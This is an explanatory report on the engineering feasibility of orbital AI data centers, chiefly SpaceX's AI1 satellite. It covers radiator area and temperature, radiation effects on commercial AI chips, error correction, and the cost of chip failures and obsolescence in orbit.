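A hotter radiator may not need less area. The Rubin estimates also include the energy needed to produce one token, the short piece of text that a language model handles at a time. Raising the coolant from 45 to 60 °C increases that energy by 29%, because hot transistors leak current and need a higher voltage. A realistic panel sheds more heat per square meter at 60 °C, so a given amount of heat requires 19% less area. But the chips produce 29% more heat for the same work, so the satellite would need about 5% more radiator area and 29% more solar power.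 The energy figures are extrapolated from a single published operating point, but they suggest that SpaceX has little to gain from running above the temperature Nvidia recommends.

A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could make the radiator panel hotter than the coolant, so the panel could be smaller. SatNews expects the industry to move toward space-rated heat pumps by 2027, while Forethought thinks they aren't worth the trouble. A rough calculation for AI1 supports Forethought. With coolant at 45 °C, a realistic panel for 120 kilowatts covers 127 square meters. A pump with half the theoretical maximum efficiency could raise the panel to 100 °C and shrink it by about 40 square meters. But the pump would draw about 41 kilowatts, which would require roughly 190 square meters of extra solar panels on Turyshev's assumptions.

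Ordinary coolant pumps need little power. Water that warms by ten degrees must flow at 2.9 kilograms per second to carry away 120 kilowatts. If the pump is 50% efficient and works against a pressure drop of two bar, it draws 1.1 kilowatts, about 1% of the power that reaches the chips. Google and Meta, which have some of the most efficient data centers on the ground, use 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling, according to Forethought. SpaceX says on *Starmind*, its website for the constellation, that its satellites will cut the power overhead of cooling "by an order of magnitude". That is plausible, although SpaceX must pay to launch the radiators that make the saving possible.

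### Turyshev's larger radiator

Turyshev's base case has 2,500 square meters of radiator for each megawatt of IT power, about twice the critics' figure, even though his worked example assumes a hotter surface. Much of the gap arises because he counts all the radiating surface, including both sides of a two-sided panel. If both sides were equally exposed, the panel itself would need to measure only 1,250 square meters per megawatt.

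In the example, the surface is at 350 kelvin, or 77 °C, and has an emissivity of 0.9. Other parts of the satellite and its surroundings block 15% of its view of space. It emits 651 watts per square meter, so radiating a megawatt of heat takes about 1,540 square meters. He adds 25% for heat from the satellite's other equipment, which raises the area to 1,920 square meters. If the surface absorbed about 150 watts per square meter from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself, the area would rise to 2,500 square meters.

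For a satellite with AI1's average computing power, this comes to 150 square meters of two-sided panel. Turyshev points out that 77 °C is already high, and the chip would be hotter than the panel. With the panel at 60 °C and his other assumptions unchanged, the satellite would need nearly 200 square meters.

### Does AI1 have enough radiator?

Tom's Hardware reports that AI1 has up to 110 square meters of deployable liquid radiators. The published figure does not make clear whether this is the area of the panel or the total of its two faces. The difference is large:

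| Meaning of 110 m² | Heat to shed | Ideal temperature | Realistic temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel area, with both faces radiating | 120 kW | 40 °C | 55 °C |
| Panel area, with both faces radiating | 150 kW | 58 °C | 72 °C |
| Both faces added together | 120 kW | 99 °C | 112 °C |
| Both faces added together | 150 kW | 121 °C | 133 °C |

SpaceX's figure of 110 square meters is almost certainly the area of one face of the panel. If it covered both faces, a realistic panel would have to be hotter than the chip's 105 °C maximum even at average power, and heat would not flow from the chip to the panel without a heat pump. *The Math Behind SpaceX's AI1*, a critical analysis of the design, calls the radiator dual-sided but spreads 150 kilowatts over only 110 square meters of surface, so it concludes that the panel would have to reach about 134 °C. Counting the second face lowers that to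 between 58 and 72 °C.

The panel reading still leaves SpaceX little temperature margin. At 55 °C, the radiator is within Forethought's range for the coolant but warmer than the 45 °C that Nvidia recommends for Rubin. At 72 °C, it is too hot for full-speed operation by either estimate of the limit. AI1 would have to shed 150 kilowatts of heat whenever its chips ran at peak power, and also at average power if its other equipment used as much power as Turyshev allows for.

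SpaceX could limit peak power to short bursts, keep the other equipment's consumption well below Turyshev's 25%, or choose chips that tolerate warmer coolant. It could also enlarge the radiator. A realistic radiator panel would need 127 square meters to shed 120 kilowatts at 45 °C, and 159 square meters to shed 150 kilowatts. Both areas are modest compared with the solar array, which would cover at least 680 square meters.

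### Is it physically impossible?

SpaceWar makes the strongest version of the objection. According to its article, SpaceX's license application relied on heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. SpaceWar accepts that heat pipes have worked on many spacecraft, but argues that tightly packed GPUs produce "orders of magnitude" more heat per square meter than a radiator can shed.

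Chips produce heat more densely than a radiator can emit it, so the radiator must be larger than the cluster. The total heat matters more, and the solar array's output limits it. On Turyshev's assumptions, AI1's array would supply about 220 watts of electricity per square meter, averaged over its life in orbit. One side of a perfect radiator at 20 °C emits nearly twice that per square meter. If SpaceX spread the heat over an area as large as the array, a realistic radiator would stay below room temperature even if it emitted from only one side. A satellite of any size with enough panels to power its chips therefore has enough area to cool them, as long as it can move the heat across that area.

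*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* applies this balance to a design that combines the solar panel, chips and radiator. Each panel measures about 1.7 meters on each side and produces one kilowatt for computing. Solar cells cover the front, and a vacuum gap keeps most of their heat away from the back. A small computing module sits at the center, against a flat sealed chamber that contains a little water. The water boils where the chips heat it, and the vapor spreads and condenses on cooler parts of the chamber. A wick draws the water back to the center. The back of the chamber radiates the heat to space without pumps or long pipes.

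Under nearly ideal conditions at 600 km, the back of each panel would be at about 24 °C. With the cheaper cells the design favors, some heat would leak through from the front and raise the back to around 35 °C. The chips would run at about 40 °C, less than half the Celsius temperature expected for Rubin on the ground, and would use slightly less energy per token. A full satellite would have 16,000 panels and 16 megawatts of computing power, and at 150 tonnes it would fit in one Starship.

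The design needs no separate radiator, but it depends on custom versions of every major component, including thin solar cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material. The satellite would be 2.2 kilometers long, and its chips would have to exchange data across thousands of panels instead of within a rack. The startup Sophia Space introduced a smaller tile based on the same principle in January 2026, according to SatNews. AI1 has a separate radiator, which lets SpaceX use ordinary racks of chips but requires pumps and a network of coolant pipes.

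### Why the space station is a poor guide

Critics often compare orbital data centers with the International Space Station, whose main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator. Tom's Hardware attributes those figures, and a cost of up to $500 million, to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The station's radiators therefore shed about 166 watts per square meter. At that rate, AI1 would need more than 720 square meters of radiator for its average load, almost seven times the area in SpaceX's design.

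Most of the difference comes from temperature. Forethought says the ammonia leaves the station's radiators at about −40 °C, because the system serves a crew and equipment that need much cooler conditions than computer chips. A realistic panel at −40 °C throughout would emit 308 watts per square meter and absorb 125 from the Earth, leaving a net of about 180, close to what the station achieves. At 55 °C, the same panel would shed six times as much heat.

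SpaceX would divide 300 megawatts of computing among 2,500 satellites of AI1's size, each with about a quarter of the station's radiator area. The Next Web instead compares the station with a whole data center of several hundred megawatts, which it says would need radiators thousands of times larger than anything on the station. Its own figure for 300 megawatts is 360,000 square meters, about 850 times the area of the station's system.

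### How heavy would the radiators be?

The station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought estimates that a modern design could shed about 175 at 20 °C. The design uses a carbon-fiber composite panel 1.5 millimeters thick that weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter. Pipes, pumps and fluid add half as much again, bringing the total to 3.6 kilograms, and each square meter would shed 633 watts. A thinner panel at 40 °C would reach about 360 watts per kilogram.

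The reader's correction would lower the estimate from 175 to 145 watts per kilogram for a panel that faces the Sun. The estimate also draws on ground tests of carbon-composite radiators built at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and Forethought takes those results to imply only about 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system. Nobody has flown panels at data-center scale with the performance Forethought assumes.

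If SpaceX can build such radiator panels, they would add little to the total cost. In Forethought's conservative scenario, radiators make up 13% of the satellites' mass and 4.5% of the cost of the whole data center. In its median scenario, they make up 8% of the mass and 2% of the cost, which is less than a data center on the ground spends on cooling over a comparable period.

Forethought also considers a pessimistic case, in which radiators make up as much as 60% of the mass and engineers cannot improve on the station's design. The extra cost per gigawatt would depend on the launch price:

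| Launch price | Extra cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $250/kg | more than $8 billion |
| $100/kg | $3.5 billion |
| $50/kg | $1.7 billion |

Cooling on the ground costs about $3 billion per gigawatt. Even Forethought's figure of $8 billion for launching a gigawatt of radiators may be too low. At $250 per kilogram, it covers about 32,000 tonnes, which implies radiators that shed 31 watts per kilogram. The space station's design could reach that only by running at around 20 °C. At the station's 13 watts per kilogram, the radiators would weigh 77,000 tonnes and cost $19 billion to launch. SpaceX could not use radiators like these on AI1 in any case, because they would weigh more than nine tonnes, over four times as much as the whole satellite.

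### What has worked in orbit so far?

When a SpaceNews reporter asked about heat in March, Musk replied that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space" and pointed to the company's more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, Tom's Hardware reports. In the June video, he argued that an AI satellite would be easier to design than a Starlink because it is "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, without the complex antennas (quoted in the Miami Herald). According to TechSpot, AI1 borrows much of its heat management from the third-generation Starlink.

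Starlink shows that SpaceX can manufacture satellites with working thermal systems in large numbers, but it is weaker evidence about a radiator for 120 kilowatts. Van Berkel assumed that the second-generation Starlink V2 mini has 40 kilowatts of solar power and calculated that it would need 19 square meters of two-sided radiator at Musk's 97 °C. Judging from photographs, he thought the real radiators were two to three times smaller. He considers cooling a 100-kilowatt satellite without pumps plausible, but his estimate does not include absorbed heat or the temperature drop between the chip and the panel.

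His power figure is probably too high as well. At the output per square meter that Forethought derived for the third generation, a V2 mini's array would produce about 20 kilowatts in full sunlight, which is a sixth of AI1's average computing load. Part of that power leaves the satellite as radio signals, and much of the rest charges batteries for the night side of the orbit. A V2 mini therefore has much less heat to shed than AI1, so one would expect its radiators to be smaller, as they are in the photographs.

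A small piece of debris could also puncture one of AI1's pipes and drain the pumped coolant. In Turyshev's model, the chance that a radiator escapes punctures is exp(−φAt), where φ is the yearly rate of punctures per square meter, A is the exposed area and t is the time in years. If one AI1 had a 90% chance of lasting five years without a puncture, a radiator ten times larger would have only a 35% chance, and more than 800 of the 8,333 satellites needed for a gigawatt would be punctured at least once. Turyshev concludes that large radiators need separate sections with valves between them, so that a leak disables only part of the system. The extra sections and valves add weight. AI1 would have redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids and debris, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*.

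The radiator on Starcloud's H100 satellite, the best-known test of a data-center GPU in orbit, "was too weak to let the chip run at full power", according to Dina Genkina, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*. The satellite is only about the size of a small refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*.

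IEEE Spectrum estimates that a 700-watt H100 needs about 1.4 square meters of radiator, or one square meter for every 500 watts. This is close to the corrected result for a panel at 20 °C that faces the Sun. Starcloud's difficulty therefore suggests that its radiator was too small for the chip, which a larger one could fix. But the flight did not demonstrate full-power cooling for even one GPU, and AI1 would carry the equivalent of a rack with dozens. Notebookcheck reports that SpaceX plans to fly the first AI1 prototypes in early 2027. Those flights would show whether the radiator unfolds properly, how hot the coolant gets at 120 and 150 kilowatts, and whether the loops stay sealed.

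## What does space radiation do to AI chips?

Radiation in orbit slowly wears chips out and occasionally makes them miscalculate. Google's test of an ordinary AI chip suggests that satellites could use such chips, at least at around 600 km and with about a centimeter of aluminum shielding. Critics of SpaceX's plan, by contrast, concluded that its satellites would need radiation-hardened chips, which are slow and expensive. Miscalculation is a more serious problem than wear, especially for training, and both get worse in the higher orbits SpaceX has applied for.

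### How particles damage a chip

Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons in belts around the planet. The inner belt lies mostly above 1,000 km but dips to a few hundred kilometers over the South Atlantic, where satellites in all of SpaceX's proposed orbits would pass through it. Solar storms add bursts of protons. Cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, arrive constantly.

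The gradual damage depends on the total ionizing dose, the radiation energy a chip absorbs over its life. Engineers measure the dose in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram, and a krad is 1,000 rads). The radiation leaves electric charge stuck in the chip's insulating layers. As the charge builds up, transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip fails.

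A single particle can also cause an immediate fault, called a single-event effect, by leaving a trail of free charge. In a memory cell, the charge can flip a bit, which stays wrong until something overwrites it. In a circuit that is calculating, it causes a brief pulse that may corrupt the result. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on protecting AI chips in satellites, cites an error rate equivalent to about 37 flipped bits per gigabyte per day for a commercial type of memory in geostationary orbit. That orbit is much higher than those of SpaceX's satellites. AI chips are especially vulnerable because many of their processing units share parts such as schedulers, so one fault can spread to all of them.

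Latch-up is the most dangerous single-event effect. The particle opens an unintended path through the chip, and current from the power supply flows along it until the power is cut. This can burn out the circuit within moments, so the satellite has to detect the surge and cut the power by itself. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) proposes dividing each satellite's computers into five-kilowatt modules, so that the satellite can switch off and isolate one module while the others keep working.

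### The case for hardened chips

Manufacturers harden chips against radiation by changing their materials and circuits. In its April survey, The Next Web said hardening raises hardware costs by 30 to 50% and reduces performance by 20 to 30%. It cited no source for these figures, and a limited search of technical papers found no primary source.

If the percentages were right, SpaceX would need more of the slower chips to do the same work, and its computing hardware would cost 1.6 to 2.1 times as much. Based on Forethought's estimate of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, that would add between $16 billion and $29 billion per gigawatt.

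The real performance penalty is probably much larger. Van Berkel says hardened chips are several manufacturing generations behind commercial ones and concludes that hardening is "not an option" for affordable AI in orbit. Griessel (2026), in *The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers*, agrees that today's hardened processors are too weak for large language models, but infers that engineers must first invent new ways to harden AI chips. SpaceX's plan for this decade therefore depends on whether unhardened chips are good enough.

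The Next Web's alternative is triple modular redundancy, in which three chips do the same calculation and the system uses the majority answer. It estimates that this would triple the electricity, cooling and mass. An AI1 satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing would do only 40 kilowatts' worth of useful work. SpaceX could detect most errors with less computing by running a calculation twice and repeating it if the answers differ, or by checking only a sample. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reserving hardened or duplicated hardware for critical functions and using commercial chips with lighter checks for the rest.

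### What Google tested

The best evidence on ordinary chips comes from Project Suncatcher, Google's research program on solar-powered AI satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues exposed Google's Trillium chip and its host server to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). Trillium is a tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's equivalent of an AI GPU, and was not hardened against radiation.

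The protons left the accelerator at 67 million electronvolts (MeV), then lost some of that energy passing through the server's case, a heat sink and the circuit board. The beam was eight centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. During the exposure, the team ran memory tests, calculation tests and a complete language-model workload.

The team estimated that a chip in a sun-synchronous orbit at about 650 km, behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The memory showed wear first, giving irregular results in stress tests after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. One chip continued to 15,000 rads, 20 times the five-year dose, and still ran the other tests correctly. The team found no permanent failure caused by accumulated dose.

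Single-event effects were much more common. The table converts the measured rates into events per year in orbit for a chip or its host.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Faults per year at 150 rads |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | 9 |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads | 3.4 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 0.4 |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 0.3 |
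| Crash caused by the TPU | 5,000 rads | 0.03 |

At one request per second, a chip makes about one silent error in every three million answers. The team thinks that rate is probably acceptable for inference.

These results weaken the argument for hardening because an ordinary chip had a wide margin against wear, and software can handle most crashes by restarting. Shielding could provide that margin. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box the size of a server rack would need about 240 kilograms, or 11 to 14% of AI1's estimated mass. Launching that shielding would cost about $360,000 at today's $1,500 per kilogram. At The Next Web's lowest figure, hardening would add $920,000 to the $3.1 million of computing hardware in each satellite, before counting the lost speed.

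### Would SpaceX's chips do as well?

SpaceX will use Nvidia GPUs, according to *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026), rather than the chip Google tested. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reported that on 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. The redesigned hardware needs its own beam tests, because sensitivity to radiation varies with a chip's circuits and manufacturing process. Chips generally became less sensitive to single particles as transistors shrank, but this trend stops at the 5-nanometer generation, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, and Rubin belongs to a later generation.

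Earlier tests of commercial GPUs are moderately encouraging. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites NASA studies in which no GPU failed permanently at doses up to 6 krad, although some needed resets. *Space AI* (2025) describes a test in which Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, kept working after a moderate dose but lost some performance.

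Google also tested only a few chips, and only with protons, so its test could not measure the risk from the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, such as iron. A heavy nucleus leaves a trail of charge much denser than a proton's and is more likely to cause latch-up. These nuclei are rare, but SpaceX would have tens of millions of chips in orbit, so even a small risk per chip could mean losing many each year.

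### How the dose changes with altitude

Google's dose estimate assumes thick shielding and a fairly low orbit. Turyshev gives rough five-year doses behind a few millimeters of aluminum. Bargatin and colleagues modeled radiation behind a thicker shield of water and aluminum in a dawn-dusk orbit at 1,600 km.

| Orbit | Shielding | Five-year dose | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 km, sun-synchronous | 10 mm of aluminum | 0.75 krad | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
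| 550 km, moderate tilt | a few mm of aluminum | 3 to 6 krad | Turyshev |
| 600 km, dawn-dusk | a few mm of aluminum | about 5 krad | Turyshev |
| 1,200 km, steep tilt | a few mm of aluminum | 12 to 20 krad | Turyshev |
| 1,600 km, dawn-dusk | about 20 mm of water and aluminum | about 5 krad | Bargatin and colleagues |

Shielding matters even at AI1's planned height of about 600 km. Behind a few millimeters of aluminum, a chip would take about two years to absorb 2 krad, the dose at which Google's memory became irregular. Behind ten millimeters, it would take about 13 years. Thicker shielding has limits, because it makes the satellite heavier and can produce secondary radiation when fast particles strike it.

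SpaceX's application covers orbits up to 2,000 km, well into the inner radiation belt. At 1,600 km, even behind the thicker shield, the dose is about 1 krad a year, nearly seven times Google's estimate. The memory would again reach 2 krad after two years, though the five-year total would stay below the 15 krad that one TPU survived. If errors rise in proportion to dose, each chip would produce about 59 silent errors and 23 uncorrectable memory errors a year. At 1,200 km behind thin shielding, the five-year dose could exceed the highest dose Google tested.

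The half of SpaceX's satellites in tilted orbits would probably receive more radiation than Google assumed, because they would fly higher and spend more time near the latitudes where the belt dips. Google's result is therefore much better evidence for AI1 at 600 km than for the whole constellation.

### What recent flights have found

*AI Infrastructure in Space* reports on a satellite at about 490 km that carried two Raspberry Pi computers and two Atlas 200 DK AI accelerators, none hardened against radiation. Over roughly four months, its operators observed no radiation errors, but overheating stopped tasks twice. They concluded that heat and power limit computing in low orbits before radiation does. This is good evidence that ordinary electronics can survive there for months, but errors that don't stop a program can go unnoticed unless someone checks its output.

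*Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an Nvidia Jetson TX2 NX, another small commercial computer, that spent a year in low Earth orbit. The experimenters found no corrupted files when they checked after six and twelve months, and they saw no sign of radiation effects. However, they did not test the accuracy of the GPU's calculations, and the computer's storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours. At the rate Google measured, a TPU would make one silent error in about 1,000 hours, so the Jetson would probably have made no silent errors in 45 hours even if it were several times more sensitive than the TPU.

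Google launched a better test on 1 October 2026, a satellite with four TPUs. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it should operate for a year, running a small language model for 15 minutes at a time because cooling is limited. If the chips ran constantly at Google's estimated dose, they would make about 35 silent errors in a year. They will make fewer errors running in short bursts, so the flight can check the beam results only roughly.

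The Next Web's remaining objection is therefore still valid: nobody has shown that commercial AI chips work in orbit at scale for years.

### What error correction misses

Most servers use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits calculated from the data. A standard version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%. If a particle flips one bit, the memory can find and correct it, but if two bits flip, it can only detect the error. Stronger codes can recover the data even when a whole memory chip fails, but Forethought puts their overhead at tens of percent.

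Forethought estimates that each GPU would have 0.01 to 0.1 errors a year that are too large to correct. Google's beam test implies 3.4 a year for its TPU, at least 34 times as many. Smaller transistors make the problem worse because one particle is more likely to flip several neighboring bits.

Error-correcting memory also cannot catch a mistake made before the data reaches it. If a particle makes a circuit calculate 9 instead of 8, the memory will store 9 with valid check bits. Google's team found wrong results that came without any memory warning, and traced most silent errors to the processor's logic and the small memories inside it.

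Such an error can last until the chip is reset. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (September 2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues ran an image classifier on a commercial programmable chip while exposing it to a beam of 20 to 58 MeV protons. The program stopped seven times, and twice it kept running but gave wrong answers. In one of those two cases, it labeled 39 images in a row as birds, although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong labels continued until a scheduled reload reset the chip.

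The board's main memory had no error correction, and a programmable chip differs from a GPU, so SpaceX's hardware may perform better. But the result shows that one fault can cause many wrong answers, while Google's estimate of one error in three million answers counts only one per fault. Google's language-model test stopped at the first significant error, so it could not show how many more would have followed. If every fault lasted until an hourly reload, about one answer in 2,000 would be wrong. Testing the chip every minute with a question whose answer is known, and reloading it after a mistake, would cut the rate to about one in 120,000.

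### Why training is more vulnerable

Errors during inference do limited damage because requests are mostly independent. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while it answers, so a satellite can reload a clean copy at any time. Neural networks also tolerate small inaccuracies. In a 16-bit format that AI systems often use, flipping the least significant bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, but flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits. A simple range check would catch that error, but some harmful errors are harder to detect.

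In training, each step changes the weights, and the next step builds on them. An error on one chip can therefore spread to every copy of the model. Operators regularly save the model's state, called a checkpoint, so that they can return to it after a fault. Turyshev estimates the share of computing time lost as:

share lost = s/c + R × (r + c/2)

Here, s is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, c is the time between checkpoints, R is the rate of faults, and r is the time needed to recover from one. The last term is there because a fault destroys, on average, half the work done between two checkpoints.

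Meta has trained a model on 16,384 GPUs on the ground. At Google's measured rate, the same number of TPUs in orbit would have an uncorrectable memory error about every nine minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and recovery takes 30, a training job would lose roughly a quarter of its time even with the best checkpoint interval. A single satellite with 72 chips, as in Nvidia's GB300 rack, would have such an error about every 36 hours, and an inference program restarted that often would lose almost no time.

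The same training job would have a silent error about every four minutes, and checkpoints do not help with errors that nobody notices. A corrupted checkpoint could preserve the damage. Forethought expects later training steps to smooth out many of these errors and suggests that better error correction may solve the problem, but Google's team says the effect of radiation on training needs further study.

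## What happens when hardware fails or goes out of date?

Workers repair and modify data centers on the ground every day. At IAD1, a 144,000-square-foot DataBank building in Virginia that NPR visited, they install servers, upgrade chips and fix faults. "We have vendors here every single day," said its manager, James Mathes. Companies that rent data centers often want in-person access to their own machines too.

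Nobody could do this on a satellite. Five data-center specialists told Brock that SpaceX's satellites, like the sealed data centers that Microsoft once put under the sea, would be expensive to deploy and impossible to expand, repair or upgrade. SpaceX has told its investors much the same about repairs and upgrades. Failure records from the ground suggest, as a rough estimate, that a satellite would lose between 15 and 38% of its chips in five years, which would raise the cost of the computing it delivers by about 8 to 25%.

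### Microsoft's data center under the sea

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest test on Earth of a data center that nobody can enter. Data Center Knowledge's *Why Microsoft Thinks Underwater Data Centers May Cost Less* (2018) reports that the project's leader, Ben Cutler, thought such a center might fail less often and cost less to run. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the team lowered a steel tube the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in spring 2018. Microsoft reported that the tube held 864 servers in dry nitrogen and stayed 117 feet down for two years.

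Servers in Microsoft's undersea data center failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, according to the company's *Project Natick* page. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 undersea servers failed in 25 months, compared with eight of 135 on land, or about 0.3% a year against 2.8%. Its undersea server total differs slightly from Microsoft's. With so few failures, the true land rate could be from about 3 to 24 times the undersea rate, but even a threefold difference would be a large improvement.

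Microsoft's team thinks the servers lasted longer mainly because nitrogen corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and because nobody was inside to bump the parts. SpaceX would benefit in both ways, since a satellite has no damp air and no people inside. The team also planned to handle failures much as SpaceX would have to, by switching off the few servers that died early and replacing all the servers about every five years.

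The reliability result may not carry over to AI satellites. Natick's servers used programmable accelerator chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*, rather than today's hot, densely packed GPUs. They did not have to survive a rocket launch or years of radiation. Microsoft could also raise the tube and study the broken servers, while SpaceX will have to diagnose faults remotely.

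Natick ended for commercial reasons. Two people familiar with the project told Brock that it met all its technical targets, but that customers preferred sites on land, which were cheaper and faster to upgrade. Sinking a data center also cost more than building one, and lowering that cost would have taken tens of billions of dollars. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations, told DCD that the technology worked but that she was not building undersea data centers anywhere. The Chinese company Highlander has deployed a commercial undersea data center off Hainan.

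This part of the comparison with Natick is unfavorable to SpaceX, whose customers would have to accept the same fixed hardware at a higher deployment cost. However, SpaceX hopes to win customers who cannot get power on land, and Natick could not have helped them because it drew its electricity from the Orkney grid.

### How many chips would die?

The usual estimate of chip losses in orbit comes from a training run at Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Forethought reads the record as a chip failure rate of about 9% a year, which matches the two largest hardware categories, 148 faulty GPUs and 72 faults in the GPUs' memory:

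(148 + 72) / 16,384 × (365 / 54) ≈ 9% a year

If all those chips were dead and nobody replaced them, 62% would still be working after five years.

But a GPU can still work after an interruption. A memory error, for example, can stop a program and leave all but a small region of the GPU usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a record of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which restarting the program could fix 73%. If those shares applied to Meta's GPU faults, the permanent loss would be between 2.4% and 7% a year.

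Meta's newer data also point to a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 30% of them, which comes to about 3% of GPUs a year at eight GPUs per server.

Newer chips are not clearly more reliable, however. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. That is a higher overall rate than in either of Meta's jobs, but the sample is small.

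| Cluster | Failures per 100 GPUs a year, all causes | GPU and GPU-memory faults only | Chips left after five years if those faults were permanent | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs | 17 | 9 | 62% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 10 | 3 | 85% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 504 B200 GPUs | 22 | not separated | not separated | *From Detection to Recovery* |

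Even the 9% could be too low for a satellite. Meta reduced its GPU interruptions partly by isolating misbehaving GPUs, and on a satellite an isolated GPU is as much of a loss as a dead one. On the ground, a technician can replace a server's power supply or processor, but in orbit the failure of such a cheap part could permanently disable several healthy GPUs. In the older Meta job, such parts caused only 21 interruptions. If each had permanently disabled a server with eight GPUs, that would have added almost 7% of all GPUs to the annual loss.

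IBM's experience is more worrying. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2 to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent, only 5 to 30% of the hardware would still work after five years. That is a worst case, because some of the failures did not need vendor repair. The actual loss in orbit would depend heavily on which faults a satellite could clear by restarting. Radiation would also cause failures that clusters on the ground don't have.

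### What would the dead chips cost?

When a chip dies in orbit, the solar panels and radiators that served it become less useful, and part of the money spent launching them is wasted. Forethought accounts for this by adding 38% to the cost of launch and all non-chip hardware, because 38% of the chips would be dead after five years. It adds nothing for the chips, since an operator on the ground would have to buy the same replacements. Its totals imply that the addition comes to about $6 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and $2.6 billion at $100.

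The 38% is too high if customers can accept a slow decline, because most of the chips that fail will have worked for part of the five years. Turyshev instead measures how much computing a satellite delivers over its life. He multiplies the cost by a penalty:

penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the rate of loss per year and T is the planned life in years. A loss rate of 10% a year over five years gives a penalty of 1.27, so each unit of computing costs 27% more than it would if nothing failed. At 20% a year the penalty is 1.58. Turyshev applies the formula to whole satellites, but it works equally well for chips. The 9% annual loss rate from Meta's older record gives a penalty of 1.25, and the 3% from its newer one gives 1.08. But at a loss of 9% a year, an operator that promised full capacity until the last day would need about 60% extra at launch.

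SpaceX could offset some of this cost by using smaller solar arrays. Forethought assumes an array about 50% larger than the satellite needs at first, to allow for wear, but a satellite needs less power as its chips fail. Without the extra panels, power would fall to 66% of its initial level after five years, while the share of chips still working would fall to 62%. SpaceX could therefore leave off about a third of the array. Forethought mentions this saving but does not include it in its model.

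Leaving the chips out of the surcharge, by contrast, makes orbit look cheaper. On the ground, a technician can sometimes get eight GPUs working again by changing a cable, so the operator doesn't have to replace them, but in orbit they would be lost. At Forethought's price for computing hardware, each 10% of the hardware that a technician could have repaired adds about $2.6 billion per gigawatt to the cost of orbit, as much as the whole surcharge at $100 per kilogram.

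### When newer chips overtake the satellite

A working chip can lose much of its value as more efficient chips become available. Forethought expects new chips to deliver five to ten times as much performance per watt every few years, so it gives a computing module an effective life of about five years. Other parts of the satellite would wear out at about the same time. Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years, and the type of solar cell it uses degrades quickly. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) adds that ultraviolet light can degrade radiators.

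Turyshev extends his formula to cover obsolescence. If a satellite's computing loses 20% of its value each year as better chips appear on the ground, and failures take another 10% a year, the five-year penalty rises from 1.27 to 1.93. At 1.93, each unit of useful computing would cost nearly twice as much as it would with no failures or obsolescence. But the calculation compares the satellite with the best chips available at each moment, and most chips on the ground aren't the best available either. A GPU kept on the ground for five years loses value to obsolescence at the same rate.

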